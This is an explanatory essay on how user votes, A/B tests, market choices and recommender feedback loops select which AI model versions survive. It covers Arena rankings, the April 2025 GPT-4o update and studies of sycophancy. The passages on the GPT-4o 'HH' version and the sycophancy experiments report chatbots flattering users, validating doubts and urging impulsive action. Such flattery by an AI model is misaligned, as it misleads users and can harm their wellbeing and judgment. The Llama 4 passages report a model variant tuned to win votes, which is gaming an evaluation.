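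Surge AI, which sells human evaluation of AI models and so has an interest in discrediting free votes, describes Arena's voters as people who skim for two seconds and click on whatever looks impressive. It says it disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it reviewed. In one of its examples, the winning answer treats a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. That voter did pick a wrong answer, since the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

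Surge AI's 52% disagreement figure is much less convincing than the cake pan example. Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who graded them or how it counted ties. If every vote picked one of two answers, random voters would produce about 50% disagreement. But random voters would not reject answers with serious errors as reliably as Arena's voters do, or produce a ranking that matches benchmarks as well as the French one does. The 52% figure may instead reflect unusually hard cases in the sample or the graders' own tastes.

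### Voters become harder to please

Voters might learn to recognize better work as they gain experience with AI. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. The share of votes marking both answers as bad averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

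The researchers tracked individual voters through anonymized network addresses and found that they became harsher, so the rise wasn't just because fussier people joined. Newcomers in 2024 also started out harsher than those in 2023. Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise, because it stayed about as large after the researchers adjusted for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts.

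Voters didn't get better at picking the stronger model. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner stayed flat over seven months, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. People seem to have come to expect more from AI without changing their minds about which answers were better.

The study used the votes to decide which model was stronger, so it cannot show whether the voters' preferences were right. If voters had learned to value something they used to overlook, some pairs of models should have changed order. The flat average suggests that this was rare or that the changes canceled out. The finding also matters for companies that collect ratings of single answers, because a rising share of thumbs-down can mean that users expect more, even if the model hasn't changed.

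### Choosing among private variants

Developers also submit unreleased models to Arena under codenames, and Arena tells visitors that their feedback can "directly influence which models move forward." Votes can therefore determine which version of a model developers release to the public.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before its Llama 4 release in spring 2025. Google had ten there between January and March. Arena let developers withdraw variants and publish only the score of the model they released. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to Arena about how it treated Cohere's models.

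Publishing only the best score inflates it, even when all the variants are equally good. Every score contains some luck, and the highest of 27 is probably a lucky one. On average it will be about two standard errors too high. With 3,000 votes for each variant, a standard error is roughly 6 points on Arena's scale, so the best score will be about 13 points too high on average. With fewer votes, the inflation is larger.

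Singh and colleagues showed how much luck can affect a model's ranking by submitting the same model to Arena twice. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can keep the better of two scores still benefits from it.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the gain. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Arena objected that this number depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which is close to what the standard error implies. This gain also fades as new votes come in after release.

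However, a variant that voters truly prefer keeps its advantage. Singh and colleagues also tested two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. The two versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between, although even these margins of error just overlap. Arena considers such differences a benefit of testing, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a problem for deployment selection because "best" here means most popular with voters.

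A trait that loses votes is much less likely to survive when a developer releases the winner from a large field of variants. Suppose nine of 27 variants leave out claims they can't support, and their shorter answers lower their popularity by one standard deviation of the other differences between variants. A variant picked at random would have this habit a third of the time, but the top scorer would have it only about 5% of the time, even if the votes measured every variant's popularity perfectly.

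*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that votes between versions of the same model are more lopsided than their overall scores predict. For example, the scores gave yi-large-preview a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. Across such pairs, the gap in log-odds was 1.37 times as large as predicted. Voters also called ties more often between versions of the same model (44%) than between unrelated models (35%).

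Bakshi and colleagues draw on an old idea from choice theory that people compare near-copies on the few details where they differ. This could be bad for an ability that looks strange. If two versions of a model write almost identical answers, except that one tells the user to hang their head over the edge of the bed, that detail may decide the vote, whereas between unrelated models it would be one difference among many.

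Testing on Arena also gives developers data they can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit for other tasks was limited. An AI judge graded ArenaHard, so Arena is right that the experiment doesn't show human votes would improve as much. But the result suggests that a model can become much better at winning leaderboard-style comparisons without improving much at other tasks.

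### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta announced that an experimental chat version of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1417 on Arena. The downloadable version was different. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental version "to optimize for human preference."

Arena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version of Meta's Maverick model. The Decoder (2025) describes that version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

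Two versions of the same model can therefore rank very far apart, and style probably explains much of the gap. The episode doesn't show that tuning for votes made the experimental version less capable. Testing this would require giving both versions the same tasks with checkable outcomes, and the published contests record only which answer people liked.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under a policy last updated in April, Arena (2026) requires a developer with an early score to confirm in writing that it will release the model it tested. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can retest the model. The rule makes the ranking less misleading, but it also strengthens deployment selection. A developer that wants the score must now release the version that voters preferred, whereas Meta could advertise a model tuned for votes and release a different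 one.

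## Product experiments and market adoption

Arena's voters know that they are judging two models, but most people in a product test don't know there is a test. The company gives them one version of the product, records what they do with it, and treats their behavior as a vote.

### How an A/B test picks a version

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how Microsoft ran such tests. A computer randomly assigns each user to either the current version or the new one for the whole test. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change. The company chooses a measure of success, such as revenue per user, and normally launches the new version if it does better. When Microsoft's property site compared six designs for a "Find a home" box, the winner raised revenue by almost 10%. A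 typical test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, showed a new version to about 10% of users for two weeks.

The best argument for these tests is that product teams are bad at predicting what will work. Only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on online experiments, describes a simple change to Bing that went untried for months because nobody saw its value. A test then showed that it raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the US, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience.

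An A/B test could also lead developers to keep an ability that users don't recognize, because nobody has to understand why a version works. But the ability has to change what users do during the test by enough to show up in the average across all users.

A product experiment is unlikely to detect the benefit of recommending the Epley maneuver, a series of head turns that treats positional vertigo. Suppose one user in 1,000 asks about positional vertigo, and the version that recommends the maneuver raises these users' chance of staying with the product from 50% to 60%. Retention across all users then rises by only 0.01 percentage points. With a million people in each group, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.07 points. The company would need about 390 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It could analyze the vertigo questions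 separately, but only if somebody already suspected that the versions differed there. Tests of whole models therefore leave most specialized abilities to chance, unless those abilities come with something that many users notice.

### Why poor search results raised revenue

A version can also do better in a test because it is worse. Kohavi and colleagues report that a bug in one experiment made Bing show very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and the ads looked more useful next to bad results. Bing's executives wanted more queries and more revenue, so a team that judged the experiment only by those metrics would have launched the bug.

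To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The experimenters decide how many users are in each group, so the number of users can't be used to judge a change. More queries per session may mean that people are struggling. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its measure of success, because satisfied people come back more often. If bad results raise queries per session by 10%, a later drop of about 9% in sessions cancels the gain in total queries. But a two-week test may end before people have changed their habits, and for several of Bing's key measures, running a test for longer did not narrow the margin of error.

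Return visits are a sensible measure for a search engine with competitors, but they can mislead when the product gives advice. Someone whose vertigo went away after the head turns has no more questions about it, while someone who took antihistamines may return every day for a week to ask why the room is still spinning. Counting visits would then favor the antihistamine answer for much the same reason that counting queries favored Bing's bug.

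### Giving users time to learn

Google had a similar problem with ads. More ads bring in more money at first, but people who keep seeing bad ones learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. An experimenter can measure this learning by showing two groups different numbers of ads for some time and then showing both the same ads. If the groups still click at different rates, the difference comes from what they learned earlier.

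*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that ads blindness depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked. Hohnhold and O'Brien used experiments to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements, so that Google didn't have to wait months for each decision. Google then halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages. A companion article, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), says that much of the method would also work for other slow changes, such as changes in how often people visit a website.

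A company can also check the combined effect of many launches. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook keeps a "holdout" group of users who get none of the changes under test. An AI company could do the same by leaving some customers on last year's model and comparing how they fare with how other customers do.

Longer tests help when users learn from experience. Users soon find out that an ad they clicked on was bad, but they may never find out that advice was bad, particularly if it flattered them.

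### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of an A/B test favoring worse chatbot behavior is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

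Automated test results looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy (excessive flattery of and agreement with the user), so the company had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good test results, and it chose to launch.

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

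*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, according to four employees, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, but the test results outweighed their objections. Return visits, on which HH did well, are the kind of measure that Bing had adopted to avoid rewarding bad service.

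The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style, but three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts also differ on the cause. The Times blames the excessive weight given to exchanges that users liked, while OpenAI says that several changes may have contributed.

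GG, the version that OpenAI restored, also flattered users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But GG was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions, so OpenAI kept it despite the flattery.

Test users had liked HH, but the public noticed the problem within days. When one user asked about a café serving soggy cereal, HH replied that the idea "has potential." People who complain online may have different tastes from the average test user. Users may also find it harder to recognize praise as flattery before they see the model praising everyone else.

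The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that a product test can lead a company to override a correct expert judgment. It doesn't show that experts should always overrule tests, since Microsoft's teams often misjudged their own ideas. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o had lost the ability to disagree with people. OpenAI's first remedy was to edit the system prompt, so the company evidently expected instructions to restore some of the balance, which would mean the ability had been suppressed.

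OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when A/B test results look good.

### Do people go back to a flatterer?

Two research groups have studied sycophancy under more controlled conditions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. One version treated the person's behavior as justified, and the other treated it as unjustified. Another 804 people read a single reply of one kind or the other to an imaginary conflict.

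In both experiments, people rated the agreeable answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. In the live conversations, agreement also left people 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They described the agreeable model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so many apparently didn't notice the flattery. In a third experiment, added in the journal version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) told some readers that a person had written the reply. This made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

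The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery because the researchers told the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Some people may have disliked the scolding more than they liked the agreement. The experiments also recorded what people said they would do, and nobody checked whether they came back.

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging AI without being told which was which. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable AI. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

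The same researchers ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, most of whom talked to an assigned AI every other day. The results suggest that a longer A/B test would not have exposed the problem with HH. People with the agreeable AI consistently found their conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did, and felt more understood as the weeks went on. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A company that looked only at product data would miss this. Participants couldn't switch to another AI, so the study doesn't show whether people eventually tire of flattery and leave.

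Asking a different question might help. In an experiment from *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people preferred the original models' answers to personal questions when asked for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained models' answers more often, but not significantly more than half the time.

### The router and the cost of waiting

Users like flattery, which may harm them, and may dislike slow reasoning, even though it helps. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router that sent each question either to a fast, cheap model or to a slower one that reasons before it answers. Altman said shortly afterward that the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports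 these figures.

Four months later, OpenAI withdrew the router for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, Go. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the December 11 release note as saying the change will "maximize choice." Users could still select the reasoning model manually. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users because answers could take minutes, and The Decoder adds that reasoning models cost OpenAI more to run. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat.

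This evidence can't show that users failed to tell good answers from bad ones, because people who recognize a better answer may still not want to wait three minutes for it. Kohavi and colleagues cite research from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in which delays of a few hundred milliseconds dramatically affected revenue and user experience. The low use before the router isn't good evidence either, since many people didn't know that a reasoning model existed. The claim about daily users also rests on one anonymous source. OpenAI could separate the explanations by showing two groups the same reasoned answer and delaying it for only one of them.

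Recognition still matters, because people who notice a benefit will accept a longer wait. If reasoning takes an extra minute but saves each user three minutes of correcting mistakes, the average saving users perceive exceeds the wait once more than a third of them notice it. With a ten-second wait, 6% would be enough. Making a model faster can therefore protect an ability that few people recognize.

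OpenAI has since changed the default for free users several times:

| Date | Default for free users | How they get more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | The router decides |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Users select the reasoning model |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | A help page describes an "auto-switching system" |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | A "Think" button makes the same model reason longer |
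| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | The model can start to answer while it is still thinking |

The June entry comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* and the October entry from its *ChatGPT release notes*. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers got GPT-6 Sol in October, while Go subscribers got the same model as free users.

The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* complained in August that free users no longer had access to OpenAI's best reasoning models, and that many didn't realize this because they assumed everyone gets the same ChatGPT. OpenAI objected that Luna, the new free model, was better than the one it replaced. In OpenAI's own tests on finance, medicine and law, Luna's share of answers with a factual error was 62% lower. The free product may have improved even though its users had no easy way to see how much better the paid one was.

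The October change addresses the wait. If a model gives a quick first answer and then adds to it, users get some of the benefit of reasoning without having to wait for a response to appear, but this approach doesn't help them judge whether the additions are right.

### Users who wanted the old model back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it also removed the older models from ChatGPT, and users protested almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two kinds of complaint. Some people had built their work around a particular model and found that GPT-5 broke it. Others missed GPT-4o's personality, including one who wrote that it had helped them through anxiety and depression. GPT-5 came out on a Thursday, and by Sunday Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back. He wrote that people were more attached to particular models than they had been to earlier kinds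 of technology.

The protest suggests that developers can also miss an ability that users recognize. Here the developer had overlooked something that customers valued and could identify because they had used it for months. If a model had an unusual ability that drew little attention, its regular users might notice the loss before anyone at the company did.

But what users valued wasn't always good for them. GPT-4o had flattered people all spring, and the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, but some users called it cold. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set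 a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Detecting distress is close to being an ability that users cannot recognize. Experts could see the improvement, but most users would never need it and might notice only the change in tone. OpenAI responded by letting people choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid." This may let users change the tone without losing the safety improvement, depending on how closely the two are linked inside the model.

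OpenAI eventually set February 13, 2026 as the date for retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), GPT-5.2 had become the most popular choice and offered more ways to recreate GPT-4o's warmth. Vocal demand had kept the old model available for about six more months. After the retirement, ChatGPT users could get any other ability they valued in GPT-4o only if a successor also had it.

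### Paying for quality that nobody can check

Economists have studied credence goods since 1973, when Michael Darby and Edi Karni described qualities that buyers can't easily judge even after using a product. Buyers can see a chatbot's price before purchase, and a programmer can find out whether its code runs by using it. But a contract clause that protects a client against a business partner's bankruptcy is a credence good, because if the partner never goes bankrupt, the client never finds out whether the clause would have worked.

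Even vertigo advice is partly like this, because some people recover within a week without the head turns. Someone who took antihistamines and recovered anyway would probably credit the pills, and would have no reason to look for another chatbot.

George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons," or bad used cars, explains how buyers' inability to judge quality can drive out good products. Suppose a careful chatbot costs $10 a month to run and is worth $12 to a customer, while a careless one costs $2 and is worth $4. If half the chatbots on sale are careful and customers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value, $8. The careful chatbot then loses money and disappears, even though customers who could recognize it would pay enough to cover its cost. With these numbers, it survives only if at least 75% of the chatbots on sale are careful.

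Akerlof's sellers know the quality of their own cars, but an AI company may not know that its model has an unusual ability. If it doesn't know, it can't advertise the ability, offer a guarantee or refuse to sell at a low price. Real customers also know more than the ones in this example, since they can read test results, try several models and ask other people.

### What businesses pay for

The best data on what businesses buy come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one connection. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined OpenRouter's public figures with records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. They found that open models, whose weights anyone can download, cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Yet open models always handled less than 30% of the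 tokens on OpenRouter.

If buyers cared only about price and published scores, the cheap models should have easily outsold the others. Many buyers evidently pay for something the benchmarks don't measure. This could be quality they discovered in their own work, but it could also be reliability, familiarity or trust in a well-known company, and the data can't separate these reasons.

Demand for capable models also varied with the task. Programmers mostly used models close to the best available, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones. This fits the idea that buyers pay for quality when they can check it, because programmers can test code by running it, while many people who need a translation can't read the result. But weaker models may translate well enough. A better test would compare what people pay for translation into languages they can and can't read.

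As prices fell, businesses moved toward better models, at least as measured by benchmarks. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, an article based on the 2026 journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, quotes their finding that the median benchmark score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. It also quotes their view that firms used the price cuts to buy better AI. This differs from Akerlof's example, in which the better product disappears.

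A business can also test models on its own past cases. A clinic that treats dizziness could take 200 old records with a known diagnosis and successful treatment, and ask two models what they would have recommended. Two hundred records would usually be enough to distinguish a model that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80%. The clinic doesn't have to find the head turns plausible, because its records show who recovered. This kind of test works less well for the contract clause, since even a large law firm may have few cases involving that kind of bankruptcy.

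Most businesses don't seem to compare models continuously. More than half of the firms in Demirer and colleagues' data used a single model in any given month. Most of the others gave more than 90% of their work to one model, which suggests they tried alternatives and then settled. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that use of a new model rises quickly and stabilizes within weeks. An advantage that takes a year to appear would therefore come too late to affect the first decision about whether to adopt the model.

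Buyers can still reward such an advantage if they trust someone else's evidence, or if the seller shares the cost of failure. A software company might charge only for problems that its AI solves, which gives it a reason to choose a model that solves them. Reputation can also help, but it takes time to build, and models are soon replaced. The ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, most of the demand came from users of the previous one. By the time a law firm learned how well an old model's contracts had held up, it would probably be using the model's successor, which might draft contracts differently.

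## Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems select which songs, videos or posts a person sees next. They have based selection on user responses for longer than chatbots have, and they are easier to study because researchers can count each time an item is shown or clicked.

Recommender systems show people a few items, record the clicks, refit the ranking to the updated record and use it to decide what to show next. An item that the system doesn't show produces no data, so an item may lack clicks because people dislike it or because hardly anybody saw it. This distortion is called exposure bias. Popularity bias is a system's tendency to show popular items more often than people's liking for them would justify. Exposure bias makes it worse, because the system keeps showing popular items and recording clicks on them while it collects little data on other items.

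### How a better video disappears

Suppose a website has two videos about vertigo. Of the people who see the thumbnails, 6% would click on the video that demonstrates the head turns and 5% on the one about antihistamines. The site doesn't know these rates, so it starts by showing each thumbnail 20 times.

The head-turn video gets no clicks with probability 0.94²⁰, or about 29%. The antihistamine video gets at least one click with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Both happen about 19% of the time. If the site then always shows the video with the higher recorded click rate, it never shows the head-turn video again. That video's rate stays at zero because nobody sees it, while the antihistamine video's rate may fall but can't reach zero after one click.

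The usual fix is exploration, which means reserving some showings for items that are behind to learn more about them. Suppose the site reserves 10%. Over 1,000 new showings of the head turns and 9,000 of the antihistamines, the head turns will have the higher click rate about 90% of the time.

Exploration continues to lose clicks once the head turns lead, because the reserved showings go to the weaker video. The site loses one click per 1,000 showings this way. Being stuck with the weaker video would lose it ten per 1,000, so a 19% risk of that means an average loss of about two, and exploration is worth it here. Exploration loses more clicks on a site where most untried videos are bad. If only 1% of people click on them, reserving 10% of showings loses five clicks per 1,000.

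But exploration only supplies missing data. If people thought the head-turn thumbnail looked silly and only 4% clicked on it, showing it more often would only give the site stronger evidence that antihistamines are more popular. An item can fail because nobody sees it or because the people who see it don't recognize its value. Most research on recommenders is about the first problem.

### The same songs in eight worlds

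In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested popularity bias with a website called Music Lab. The site offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, who could listen to, rate and download any song. An independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

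The researchers randomly split the people who saw download counts into eight "worlds" of about 700, each with its own counts starting at zero. Every world had the same songs and a comparable audience, so the experiment in effect ran the same history eight times.

They ran the experiment twice. In one version, the songs appeared in random order. In the other, the site sorted them by downloads for everyone outside the independent group, which made it a very simple recommender system. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) gives the figures below. Inequality ranges from 0, when all songs get equal downloads, to 1, when a single song gets nearly all of them.

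| Measure | Independent group | Download counts visible |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality, random order | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Inequality, sorted by downloads | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Average gap in a song's share between worlds, random order | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Average gap in a song's share between worlds, sorted by downloads | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

The gaps for the independent group are between random halves of that group. The average song had about 2.1% of downloads, so a gap of 1.3 percentage points is large. Watts, quoted in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*, mentions a song that ranked first in one world and 40th in another.

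The two versions had different audiences (36% female in one and 74% in the other), so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of sorting. But the difference in audience probably doesn't explain the jump in inequality, since inequality in the independent group was slightly lower in the sorted version.

Salganik and colleagues still found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, though the rest could have almost any level of success. They measured quality by popularity with the independent group, so the experiment doesn't show whether listeners overlooked songs that were good by some other standard.

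Krumme and colleagues found that download counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Listeners still judged songs for themselves, so obscure songs did poorly mainly because few people played them. In a simulation that extended the sorted version from 2,500 listens to 100,000, downloads per 100 listens rose from about 39 to 51 as people found more of the songs they liked, and inequality also rose.

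*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' apparent popularity, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

Popularity bias can therefore partly correct itself when people can judge an item in a few minutes. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how this might work. Many people follow the crowd, but a substantial number choose what is best, and their choices give later people a reason to do the same. There may be too few such people in the vertigo example, because most people who see the head turns don't know whether they work, whereas a listener knows within a minute whether they like a song.

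### Learning from one's own recommendations

Unlike Music Lab's site, most commercial systems try to learn what each person likes, using clicks that their own earlier recommendations influenced. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated this in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), with communities of 100 users and ten new items per round. In every round, each user picked one item based on its position in the list and how much they expected to like it.

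The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one based on users' true preferences. To measure how alike users' choices became, they paired each user with the most similar user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen.

When systems learned from the data only once, users became slightly more alike and then drifted apart again. When systems retrained in every round, all except the random one made users more alike than the ideal system did, and the effect grew with each cycle without making users better off. Users who got less value from the recommendations tended to have the most homogenized choices. This doesn't prove that the homogenization harmed them, because people with unusual tastes may be hard to serve in any case.

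On average, the simulated users knew 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it. The narrowing therefore came almost entirely from what the system showed them, and it would presumably have been worse if they had also misjudged what they saw. Because the simulation used fixed tastes and a small population, it shows how the loop can narrow choices, but not how much it does so on real platforms.

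Weighting the recorded choices to correct for the system's influence can repair some of the damage. When Chaney and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test, users became both better off and less alike. For example, if an item had a one-in-ten chance of appearing, the system can count each click on it ten times. An item that had no chance of appearing has no clicks to weight, so the system needs to explore by showing it to some users.

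### Exploration on real platforms

An ordinary A/B test can understate the value of exploration. If users in the test group discover a good new video, the system may start recommending it to the control group too. Su, Wang and colleagues avoided this in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), a study on a large video platform, by dividing the catalog as well as the users, so that each group saw only its own share of the items. With exploration, about 50% more items reached large audiences over three months. But showing untested items worsened short-term results, so a company that relied on brief tests might abandon exploration.

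More variety is not enough to please users. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports live tests on a platform with billions of users. One version of the recommender spread its choices more evenly over a catalog of 10 million items. Users saw more varied and more obscure items but did not enjoy the platform significantly more, and a stronger version of the same change did slightly worse.

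Another version got four times the usual training reward whenever a user enjoyed an item on a topic they hadn't engaged with in the past week. It got no reward for recommending an item on such a topic if the user ignored it. Over six weeks, this version significantly improved users' enjoyment and brought them back on more days. They also engaged with more topics than the control group, and the gap widened over time.

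This successful version had looked worse on historical data, where its accuracy in predicting users' choices fell by at least a tenth, perhaps partly because those users had been choosing from the old system's recommendations. Chaney and colleagues warn that testing on such data favors systems similar to the one that produced it. A developer who judges a new model by comparing its answers with the old model's most popular answers could underrate the new model for the same reason.

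Most of the benefit of exploration may come from learning rather than from novelty itself. *PIE* (2023) describes a live test in which strong connections between users and the creators they follow rose by 3.5% when the system showed unfamiliar content and learned from the responses, but by only 0.55% when it showed such content without learning from them.

A system can also look outside its own records for interests it hasn't seen. In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026), a language-model agent recommended 20 YouTube videos to each participant. Half were based on the person's viewing habits, and half on guesses about interests the person hadn't shown on YouTube. Participants watched each video and said whether it was something they would want to watch.

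The agent succeeded with 45.3% of its guesses about new interests when it saw only a person's YouTube history, and with 58.3% when it could also see their Google searches, Amazon activity, and Twitter posts and likes. This was a small proof of concept, but it suggests that many interests are missing from a platform's data only because the platform never gave people a chance to show them. Participants judged the videos after watching them, so an unappealing thumbnail couldn't deter them.

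### What people click on and what they want

Exploration helps a system learn what people will click on, which may differ from what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a system to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

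Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. While the considered self is interested, each item is worth v, and the time it takes could have been spent on something else worth W. After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing, but each item still has a probability p of drawing the impulsive self on to the next one. If the user visits at all, the averages are

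items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of the visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Each formula starts with the items the user wanted on reflection, then accounts for those the user watched on impulse, which make the visit longer but less valuable. The table uses W = 1 and v = 1.5.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
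| Holds the considered self's interest longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot tell the two kinds of 14-item visit apart, although one is worth seven times as much to the user. If the platform makes its content any more compulsive than in the last row, visits have negative value and the user stops coming. The platform would see steady growth followed by the user's sudden exit.

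Kleinberg and colleagues don't treat compulsive content as always bad. If videos that are harder to stop watching are also better, longer visits can mean happier users, up to a point.

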